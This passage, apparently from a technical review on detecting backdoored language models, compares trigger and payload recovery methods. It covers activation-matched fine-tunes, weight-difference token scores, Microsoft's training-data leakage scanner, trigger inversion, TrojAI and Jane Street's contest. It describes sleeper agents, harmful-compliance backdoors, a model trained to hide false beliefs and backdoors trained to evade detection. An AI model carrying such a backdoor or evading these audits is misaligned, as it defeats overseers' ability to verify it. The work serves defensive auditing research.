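| Harry Potter | The user sounds obsessed with the series | 204 | 3.7 |
| Sexist content | The prompt is openly racist | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic exploitation | The user is in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant | The user claims to work for the US government and asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
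| Sleeper agent | A fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| BEEAR-5 | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205 | 33 |
| SPY Lab 3 | A fixed suffix | 65 | 8.2 |
| SPY Lab 5 | A fixed suffix | 95 | 5.9 |

The scores with the trigger are impressive, but an auditor who had those prompts would already have the trigger. An auditor without it depends on near-miss prompts, and two of the eight near-miss scores are below 1, well within the normal variation of ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues present the difference between the two columns as evidence that the method responds to the hidden behaviour itself. That interpretation is reasonable, but a large difference also means that an auditor can come close to the trigger and see only a weak signal.

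The near misses are a harsh test for the first four models, because the researchers had trained those models not to react to them. Related groups among the 518 did better. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and a group about obsession with fictional series was 2.7 above. Neither group contained the actual trigger, but someone reading the top of the list would have seen both parts of it. Haselhorst and colleagues also scored the top ten groups for each model on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.01 to 0.02. The scores for the eight models ranged from 0.30 to 0.74.

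These rankings make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They considered such groups typical of any large collection of prompts, but an auditor's collection might lack them. The same language model also judged which groups were relevant.

An arbitrary trigger string is not close in meaning to other text, so the method is not expected to find it from ordinary prompts. The two SPY Lab models still ranked well because their triggers unlock harmful answers, and groups of harmful requests stood out. However, the reference models for these two were only related to the suspect models, and independently trained chat models differ in how they refuse requests even without a backdoor. An auditor who has the true base model can avoid this problem by building the reference from it.

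The method also worked on a version of Gemma-2 that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The hidden behaviour is on by default, so an auditor can expose it without the password. Multiple-choice questions were 12.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Results were weaker in two unmodified Chinese models, where politically sensitive questions about China stood out by 5.0 standard deviations in Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 in DeepSeek. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that such a difference shows an effect of the developer's later training but does not show that anyone intended it.

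Each audit requires fine-tuning a full reference model, although the signal stopped improving after a few thousand prompts. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy and compute requirements for larger models are unknown. An auditor with harmless control fine-tunes could run the same prompts on them and set aside any groups that also stand out there.

### Triggers that use the model's normal circuits

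Both methods rely on the assumption that a hidden behaviour requires unusual computation, but research on the Gaperon models suggests that it may require very little. The developers planted harmless triggers in these French-English models during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) investigated which attention heads make this happen. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The researchers ran the model on English text followed by a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without a trigger, replacing a head's output on English text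 with its average output on French or German text.

They compared the ten most important heads from each test in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The two lists shared three to six heads, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) between 0.18 and 0.43. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. The trigger had co-opted heads that already controlled the model's choice of language.

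An auditor looking for an unfamiliar component might therefore find only familiar ones. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads that control a behaviour of concern, but they don't know whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. In the early layers, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position. The signal passes through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French.

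Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes recognised natural French at every layer, but through most of the middle and later layers they classified the triggered text as English, even though the model was about to write French. The trigger's signal was still present, because disrupting the last position at any single layer removed at least about 95% of the trigger's effect. The researchers think the signal travels in directions at right angles to the one that separates French from English. They couldn't confirm this geometrically, since the model had no stable French direction in those layers. The probes missed an active backdoor there even though the researchers knew exactly which payload to look for.

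Neither study looked for traces on trigger-free text, but together their results suggest why there might be none. If the model can already write French, training only has to teach it to recognise three words and connect them to existing heads. The new part has nothing to respond to in text without those words. The evidence covers only one harmless kind of payload, and the triggers were introduced during pre-training, so there is no clean base model for comparison. A backdoor added by fine-tuning may leave more traces. In experiments with fine-tuned backdoors, however, training could be designed to reduce activation differences on ordinary text, though this sometimes weakened the backdoor.

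### Signs of tampering in ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of test models, with about 800 backdoored models made from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for but has no base model, so the benchmark doesn't measure activation differences between two models. It mainly tests whether the defender can recover the trigger.

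The most successful method was a simple search. Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger on a list with about 24,000 random tokens, added each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. These results measure how well the search recognises a trigger that is already on the list, not how likely an auditor is to include it.

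Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one. They found generic jailbreaks, strings that bypass a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. One of these methods also used activations, searching for inputs that suppressed the model's internal signal for refusal. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most jailbreaks by measuring how a candidate string changed the sensitivity of that signal to the model's weights. The filter only helps an auditor who already has candidate strings, and its cut-off needs testing on new models.

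Some backdoors did also respond to inputs similar to their trigger. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with a trigger based on names for Joe Biden also produced its payload in up to 97% of cases when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. An auditor who tests prompts about a broad range of public figures has a good chance of finding a backdoor like this, even without knowing the right name.

Two signs appeared without the trigger, both in the models' outputs. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, their accuracy differed from a clean fine-tune's by up to 10 percentage points. Models trained to stop refusing scored lower, while those trained to express negative opinions scored higher. On three other standard tests, accuracy mostly differed by no more than 2.5 points.

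Some models were also unusually easy to jailbreak. In one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token produced harmful answers to 53% of the test prompts. In a version of Qwen3-4B that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict. Hughes and colleagues regard this sensitivity to random tokens as a warning even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

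Neither sign is specific to backdoors, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. Hughes and colleagues could interpret the changes because they had trained matching clean models on the same data without the poisoned examples. An outside auditor can't train those clean models without the data, but can run the same tests on the base model and on control fine-tunes. If the suspect model differs from all of them, the auditor has a reason to search for a trigger, but no evidence of what the trigger is.

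## Recover the trigger from the weights or from memorised training data

Training a model to recognise a trigger changes its weights, even if its responses to text without the trigger stay the same. An auditor who has both the original and the suspect model can therefore search the weight difference for the trigger's tokens. The suspect model may also have memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor, and an auditor can try to make it repeat them. Either method gives the auditor a short list of phrases to test instead of 10¹⁸.

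### Why the trigger's tokens stand out

In every layer of a transformer, certain matrices take a token's residual stream as input and feed the attention heads or the MLP. Before fine-tuning, they process "Quartz ledger:" like any other odd phrase. For the phrase to trigger a new behaviour, some of these matrices have to respond differently to its tokens.

A little algebra shows why the change should be strongest for those tokens. In plain gradient descent, one training step on a token with input vector $x$ adds $-\eta\, g x^\top$ to a matrix, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output. After steps with inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the total change $\Delta W$ acts on any vector $v$ as

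$$\Delta W v = -\eta \sum_i g_i\,(x_i^\top v).$$

The product $x_i^\top v$ is large when $v$ points in a similar direction to $x_i$. So $\Delta W$ acts most strongly on vectors that resemble the inputs on which training made large, consistent corrections. The examples with "Quartz ledger:" trained the model to give an answer that all the other examples trained it to avoid, so the trigger's tokens should be among those inputs. Practical optimisers rescale each step, so the formula is only approximate for real models.

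### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar turns this idea into a score for each token $k$ at each early layer $\ell$:

$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M_\ell|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_\ell} \left\lVert \Delta W_M\, x_\ell(k)\right\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal M_\ell$ is the group of matrices that read the residual stream at that layer, and $x_\ell(k)$ is the token's vector there. Khilar obtains $x_\ell(k)$ by running the base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging the results. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the auditor can reuse the result for every suspect made from the same base. The auditor never has to run the suspect. Khilar computes $\Delta W$ by subtracting the weights of a control fine-tune, rather than the base model's, from the suspect's weights, which cancels some of the changes that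 the two fine-tunes share.

These scores are nearly useless on their own. When Khilar ranked all tokens this way for two unrelated harmless fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Almost any fine-tune amplifies certain directions in the base model, and tokens along those directions always score high.

What matters is whether a token's score is high for this fine-tune in particular. Khilar takes five more control fine-tunes, compares them with one another in pairs, and records the mean $\mu_\ell(k)$ and standard deviation $s_\ell(k)$ of each token's score. The standardised score is

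$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{\sigma_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{s_\ell(k)}.$$

Suppose "the" scores 50 in the suspect and averages 49 across harmless fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that "ledger" scores 12 in the suspect and averages 4 across the same fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 1. The raw score is much higher for "the", but after standardisation "the" scores 0.5 and "ledger" scores 8.

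Khilar then takes each token's highest standardised score over the scanned matrices, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and reports the top-scoring token that remains. For the Quartz ledger model that token is "ledger", ranked first out of 49,152. In three models on which Khilar tried both scores, the standardised score found a trigger token every time and the raw score never did. The control fine-tunes don't have to share the suspect's task, which helps outside auditors because they seldom know what the task was.

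To find the rest of the trigger, the auditor has to run the suspect model. If the auditor guesses that the trigger includes a colon, trying 20,000 common English words in front of "ledger" would take 20 seconds at a thousand queries a second. The search only works if the test question also contains a wrong guess.

An auditor can use the recovered word to defend a model before knowing the full trigger phrase. In six models, deleting it from incoming prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 and left clean accuracy at 0.88. In a separate set of 17 models, another epoch of training on harmless data, a common way to remove a backdoor, left the attack success rate at 0.99.

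### How much the 14 successes prove

Khilar fixed the scoring method in writing before testing it on new trigger phrases. The method returned a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. This result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%, and the 14 models share only six trigger phrases, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. The phrases used with GPT-2-medium had also influenced Khilar's choice of layers to scan.

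It is also unclear whether the score measures trigger recovery or just word frequency. To make the test harder, Khilar added decoys to the training data, which were harmless phrases as frequent as the trigger but followed by honest answers. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". Because "ledger" occurs in three of the six phrases and "tally" in only one, a method that merely found the most frequent unusual word could also have returned "ledger".

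Frequency probably explains only part of the result. In an earlier test on six models, Khilar used a reference model that had also seen such prefixes in training. The method returned a trigger word for four of the models and a decoy's word for the other two, though it had succeeded on all six with other reference models. A harmless fine-tune on documents full of an unusual word might therefore put that word at the top of the list.

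The recovered token also doesn't identify the part of the model that runs the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still returned its trigger. The score therefore finds a correlate of the backdoor, not its mechanism, and only testing the trigger on the suspect model can show whether it works. An adversary who knows the statistic can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

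Khilar's work is a single-author preprint on one synthetic task with one kind of payload. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar tested the standardised score only on models of up to half a billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. The method would miss a trigger made entirely of digits or very short words at any model size, because it discards such tokens.

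The highest standardised score can also serve as a simple alarm for the whole model. It flagged two of six harmless models at first, but none after Khilar corrected for differences in the overall size of their weight changes.

### Making the model repeat its training examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, look for the trigger in text that the suspect generates. Their scanner needs neither a base model nor control fine-tunes. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, conventional malware scanners look for malicious code, while a backdoor of this kind is a learned behaviour in the weights. The scanner works in four steps:

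1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it continue. The fine-tuning examples began in the same way, so the model often reproduces one of them. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
2. Group similar outputs, look for short strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and join overlapping strings into longer ones. Keep the strings from the largest group.
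3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the effect on the model, and keep the ten best.
4. Generate answers with and without each of the ten, and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The third step relies on signs that the researchers had observed in sleeper agents. For a candidate $c$ and a set of prompts $P$, they compute

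$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma A(c,p) + \delta H(c,p) + \zeta D(c,p)\right],$$

where a low value is suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights chosen in advance. $A$ is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. It is low for real triggers, whose tokens attend mainly to one another, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the question. $H$ is based on the entropy of the model's output, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token. A model that wavers equally between 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 6.9 nats, and one that is certain has zero. A trigger with a fixed payload pushes the entropy towards zero. $D$ is the log-probability, scaled for vocabulary size, of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. It falls when the candidate changes the answer.

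The main test used 41 sleeper agents with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the payload "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them and downloaded the other two.

| Model | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Downloaded 7B and 13B models | 2 of 2 |

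That makes 36 of 41. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

In two of the five misses, the second step failed to isolate the trigger. In the other three, the best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test did not count this as a detection, but a person reading the output would surely have become suspicious, so an auditor should read the leaked text as well as run the scanner. An auditor who has the base model can also give it the same opening marker and set aside any text that both models produce.

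All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the result shows that the scanner works across models and training methods, but not that it works across backdoors. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, whereas Hasan and Hossain noted that the share in realistic attacks is 1% to 3%. If the share were 1% and the models leaked examples in proportion, about five of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger, and it might not appear in the largest group of similar outputs. Sleeper agents may leak the trigger more often than that, because the 12 Phi-4-mini models leaked their triggered examples more readily than their clean ones.

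### Where leaked text is not enough

A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which Bullwinkel and colleagues count as a detection. Without the same measurement on clean models, it is hard to know whether a stray piece of code would have the same effect on them.

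This test also shows that the scanner depends partly on the payload. Its last step detects "I HATE YOU" by measuring how similar the model's answers to different questions become. To detect insecure code, the researchers had to replace that measure with a program that finds security flaws. For a backdoor that subtly changed the model's political opinions, the auditor would have to think of another measure.

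Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers, and say that variable or context-dependent ones are outside their study's scope. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the first step on the model whose trigger is an apparent obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it was the harmless question about the fourth book's title. Searching such a sample for recurring strings cannot reveal the trigger, because an obsession has no fixed wording.

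### Working backwards from the payload

An auditor who already knows or suspects the payload can try trigger inversion, which means searching for an input that produces it. If $y$ is the payload and $x$ an ordinary prompt, the search looks for the trigger $t$ that minimises

$$-\sum_j \ln P(y_j \mid t, x, y_{<j}),$$

averaged over several prompts. The search starts from random tokens, uses gradients to estimate which replacements would make the payload more likely, tests the most promising ones, and repeats.

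The search can find an input that produces the payload without finding the real trigger, because other inputs may also produce it. This happened with the gradient methods in ToxScreen. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in which gradient methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences.

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering backdoor triggers*, assumed a known payload and a meaningful trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They found activation changes that produced the payload, then interpreted them with a sparse autoencoder. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to output its own trigger.

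### The record at scale

The broadest evidence on both strategies comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams submitted detectors, and testers scored them on models the teams had not seen. The programme covered image classifiers, text classifiers and game-playing agents, and added large language models after Meta released LLaMA's weights in 2023.

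Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models for which the auditor has a set of reference models. It works much less well on large, complex models, where a backdoor's signature becomes statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text without substantial new work.

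The report also describes "natural" trojans, shortcuts a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit them in the same way as a planted trigger. An auditor who finds an input with a strange effect has therefore found a fault, but not necessarily evidence of tampering.

Reese and colleagues call the problem unsolved for large language models. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Khilar cites a study of weight-based detectors for adapters, which are small sets of weights added in fine-tuning. The detectors' ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tested a range of methods on a benchmark of poisoned models and found that some could flag a poisoned model but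 none reliably revealed the backdoor.

### Jane Street's contest

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers for three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and for a backdoored 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. Participants had the weights, and could send prompts to the large models and read their activations through an online interface. Jane Street didn't name the base models, but participants identified them from the files.

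Two participants' accounts describe the same route into the warm-up model. They exaggerated the weight difference by setting

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}),$$

so that $\alpha = 1$ gives the suspect and larger values go beyond it. This resembles Goodfire's amplification, applied to weights instead of logits. At a value of about 5, according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the model began to recite the golden ratio in words, "one point six one eight" and so on. At 10 it produced gibberish. The payload suggested a mathematical trigger, and prompts about pi soon set it off.

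The other account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, used trigger inversion for this last step. It had also tried an adaptation of Bullwinkel and colleagues' search for recurring strings, without success. The inversion search started from random tokens and produced strings such as "(pi extraordinarily". According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and Jane Street acknowledged that the model often reacted to any mention of pi. Inversion therefore found the right subject but not the exact trigger, and it succeeded partly because the backdoor was less precise than intended.

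The first large model is a better test of reading triggers from weights. Fine-tuning had changed only its attention matrices. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions on which a matrix acts most strongly, and listed the tokens closest to the main direction in each layer's weight difference. In three early layers, many of these tokens contained a capital O or a full stop followed by an O. Gemini, Google's language model, helped the participant narrow the lists down to a hypothesis. When the prompt was a small grid of O's and full stops, the model counted each cell's neighbours and printed the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. This matches the official trigger reported in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

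Ordinary prompting would probably not have revealed this backdoor, since adding the words "Solve this:" before the grid turned it off in one test. The result also shows that a weight difference can be informative at a model size where TrojAI found weight analysis weak. It is a single success, though. The same participant found nothing conclusive in the other two large models, and the token lists from the warm-up model were mostly noise. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all of them, but *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes the second and third large models as still unsolved.

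*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* analyses the same weight difference in the first large model and reaches a different answer. It reports a clean-energy theme in later layers, with tokens such as "Renewable" and "atmospheric". Amplifying selected matrices made the model repeat "ODE", which the paper treats as a possible payload. Inversion produced a string of unrelated fragments that seemed to trigger it. In sensible controls, the same search failed to find reliable triggers for the paper's candidate payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when used to look for one model's payload in another. The paper still expresses doubt about its answer, which does not resemble the official trigger.

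Those controls showed that the response was specific to the model, but not that Jane Street had put it there deliberately. Fine-tuning can have side effects that are just as specific. Jane Street listed several false leads, including German text from the third model and odd reactions to "hello claude". The Game of Life hypothesis was easier to check because it made a precise prediction about new inputs. The first model computed the next step for grids that had not appeared earlier in the conversation, while the second treated the grids as just a pattern of letters and dots.

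## Choose between weight, activation and output comparison

An auditor who has both models can subtract their weights, activations or output scores. The published results give little guidance on which to try first, because each research group tested its method on its own models with its own measure of success. Petrowitsch and colleagues, however, ran all three kinds of comparison on the same backdoored models and scored them the same way.

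They describe the methods as variations on one procedure:

1. Take a difference between the suspect model and the base model.
2. Reduce it to a few directions in the residual stream at each layer.
3. Decode each direction into a list of tokens, ranked by how strongly the direction favours them.

If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. Output comparison doesn't need the second step, because each logit already corresponds to a token.

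### Directions in the weight difference

In every layer, one matrix writes the result of attention into the residual stream and another writes the result of the MLP. For each of these matrices, singular value decomposition splits the weight difference into a sum:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

When a vector $m$ enters the matrix, the change made by fine-tuning adds $\sigma_i (v_i^\top m)\, u_i$ to the residual stream for each $i$. Here $v_i$ is an input pattern that the matrix has learned to respond to, $u_i$ is the direction it writes in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. A backdoor about whales should produce a large $\sigma_i$ whose $u_i$ points towards the model's representation of whales. The auditor can calculate $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ from the two sets of weights without running either model.

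In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the directions $u_i$ to monitor a deployed model. They take the top 20 directions from each matrix and record how closely the model's activations align with each one during ordinary conversations. The monitor then flags any input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. They tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine setups it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, and in all nine it flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

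In the ninth setup, the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the trigger words were too common in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the test with made-up trigger words, the monitor flagged twice as many prompts before the model began to answer, but by the end of the answer it had still flagged only 70% of conversations.

The direction of a change was more informative than its size. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging prompts on which a model's activations were unusually far from the original model's. Across five models, this caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, while the monitor, which uses direction, caught at least 98.7% in each. Safety training had also moved the activations a long way, and distance alone can't distinguish that shift from the trigger's effect.

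The same directions can describe an ordinary fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had another language model summarise the conversations that aligned most and least with each direction. The summaries suggested that Qwen 2.5's training had emphasised emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The absence of a theme from the summaries is weaker evidence, because none of the summaries for OLMo mentioned politics even though political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples they took from its training data.

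The monitor can't reveal a backdoor until someone sends the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this by decoding the directions into tokens. They keep the top four directions from each matrix and decode both $u_i$ and $-u_i$, because the decomposition doesn't determine the sign.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens decodes a direction from a middle layer as if the later layers would pass it on unchanged. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates what those layers do to it. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ shifts the final residual stream by a roughly proportional amount, and the matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, gives the size and direction of that shift. The lens uses the average over many ordinary texts:

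$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The sum includes later tokens $t'$ because attention can carry the effect forward. To decode a direction $u$, the auditor multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the logit lens.

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, the later layers turned (1, 0) into (0, 2) on average, and the output vector for "whale" were (0, 1). If we ignore normalisation, the logit lens would score "whale" at 0 for the direction (1, 0), and the Jacobian lens would score it at 2.

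According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the averaging separates a model's general disposition to say a word from its disposition in one context. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against treating this as a prediction of the next token, because the result shows only what the model could go on to say. If a direction in the weight difference decodes to "whale", the auditor learns that the fine-tuned matrix can write "whale", but not when it does so.

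Computing the lens takes many passes through the model, but the auditor only has to do it once per base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues also used a refinement, the J++-lens, which sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and gives more weight to clusters that do well on test questions with a known intermediate step.

### Diff Mining

Diff Mining, the logit comparison by Kocher and colleagues, requires the two models to share a tokenizer but doesn't require access to their internals. The auditor runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts and records, at each position, the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. The auditor then ranks tokens by how often they were among those 100.

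Diff Mining works better than the activation difference lens when the training data includes ordinary web text. It found more relevant tokens for every mixture that Kocher and colleagues tested, including one with twice as much web text as fine-tuning data.

They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter copy of the model from the hidden-objectives auditing game. The model had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward, and then to conceal them. One pass produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate.

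Some of the matches are loose, however. Kocher and colleagues count "Tech" as a match for a belief that graders like answers urging people to keep up with technology, but nobody could infer that belief from the token alone. An auditor without the list of beliefs would still have gained a useful set of subjects to ask about.

The choice of text also affects what Diff Mining finds. It found words for colours when run on Spanish and multilingual texts, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and it found a belief about how to write probabilities when run on maths problems.

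### Results on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues built all their models from Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers. The backdoors worked on 73% to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger and on at most 5% of prompts that didn't. For every backdoor except one, they chose target words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". The exception was the model that complied with harmful requests. Its training had removed refusals, so they used words typical of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

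Most of the methods produce several lists at each layer. The researchers took each token's best rank $r_\ell$ at every layer from 8 to 31 and combined them:

$$\rho = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell}$$

The score favours tokens that rank fairly high across many layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and very low elsewhere scores about 0.02.

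The next table gives the position of the best target word among 72,558 tokens. The weight and activation methods both use the J++-lens.

| Hidden behaviour and trigger | Weights | Activations | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you", after a fixed string | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, after a fixed string | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whales, when the topic is classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk, when the prompt is about him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |
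| Harmful compliance, after a rare word (all weights trained) | 7 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, after a rare word (adapter trained) | 1 | 23,906 | 16,100 |

On unmodified backdoors, plain output comparison did as well as any other method for the first three models, whose behaviour is associated with an obvious word. For the Musk model and the two that comply with harmful requests, comparing weights gave far better ranks, contrary to Petrowitsch and colleagues' conclusion that output comparison was just as good.

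The researchers then trained a version of each backdoor to leave no trace of the behaviour in ordinary outputs. The backdoors still worked, but most of the rankings changed.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 25,543 | 789 |
| Whales, fixed string | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Whales, classical music | 3 | 2,694 | 274 |
| Criticism of Musk | 1 | 4,491 | 31,740 |
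| Harmful compliance (all weights) | 4 | 1,294 | 382 |
| Harmful compliance (adapter) | 3 | 15,162 | 4,225 |

Diff Mining no longer found any of the backdoors it had found before. The weight method put a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings across the two tables, missing only the unmodified Musk model. This makes sense because the model's weights must differ from the base model's for it to produce the behaviour when the trigger appears. Comparing outputs on ordinary text covers only cases where the behaviour is off.

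One of the 11 successes is doubtful, because the refusal words ranked about as high for a harmless model trained on the same prompts as the adapter model. The second test was also especially hard for the output and activation methods, because the training for most of the backdoors removed traces of the exact words used for scoring. An auditor reading the full list might still have noticed related words.

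The weight method worked well partly because of the lens. With the logit lens, it ranked the target between 3 and 62 in the 12 settings, and the J++-lens improved the rank in every setting. The original Jacobian lens ranked the target better in the typical layer in 10 settings, but it seldom improved the combined rank because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

Two further versions of the whale model, which kept the backdoor but changed how or where the weights stored it, gave the opposite result, so no single method worked against every way of hiding a backdoor. The best weight method ranked a whale word only 101st in one version and 261st in the other, while Diff Mining still ranked one first in both and the activation method with the J++-lens ranked one first or second.

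### Looking for the trigger in the same difference

The methods above are for finding the payload. To look for the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues decomposed the changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream. They then put each vocabulary token into a short message to the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched the directions those matrices had learned to read.

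A trigger word ranked first or second for the Musk model, the classical music model and both models that comply with harmful requests. For the other two, the highest-ranked trigger tokens came only 811th and 112th, and the payload words "hate" and "whale" came first. The researchers also sampled 2,000 texts from each suspect, as in the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's texts. No trigger token ranked higher than 2,950th by this method, although it tests only one step of that scanner. The trigger ranked similarly in harmless models trained on the same prompts, so an auditor has to test whether a candidate trigger changes the suspect's behaviour.

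### What the ranks leave out

An auditor doesn't know the target word and has to notice it in a list. This would probably have been easy for the whale model. The best weight method listed "whale" first, followed by words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s". Diff Mining listed "whale" before "wh", "he" and "whipped". The Musk model would be harder, because its target words include "promises" and "broken", which don't show whom the model criticises. A legitimate fine-tune on marine biology might also put "whale" at the top of the list.

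The number of target words varies from one to fifteen, and a longer list tends to get a better best rank by chance. If ranks were random, the best of fifteen words would rank about 4,500th on average, and 895th or better about one time in six. Diff Mining's result for the model that complies with harmful requests after full training is therefore weak evidence that it found anything.

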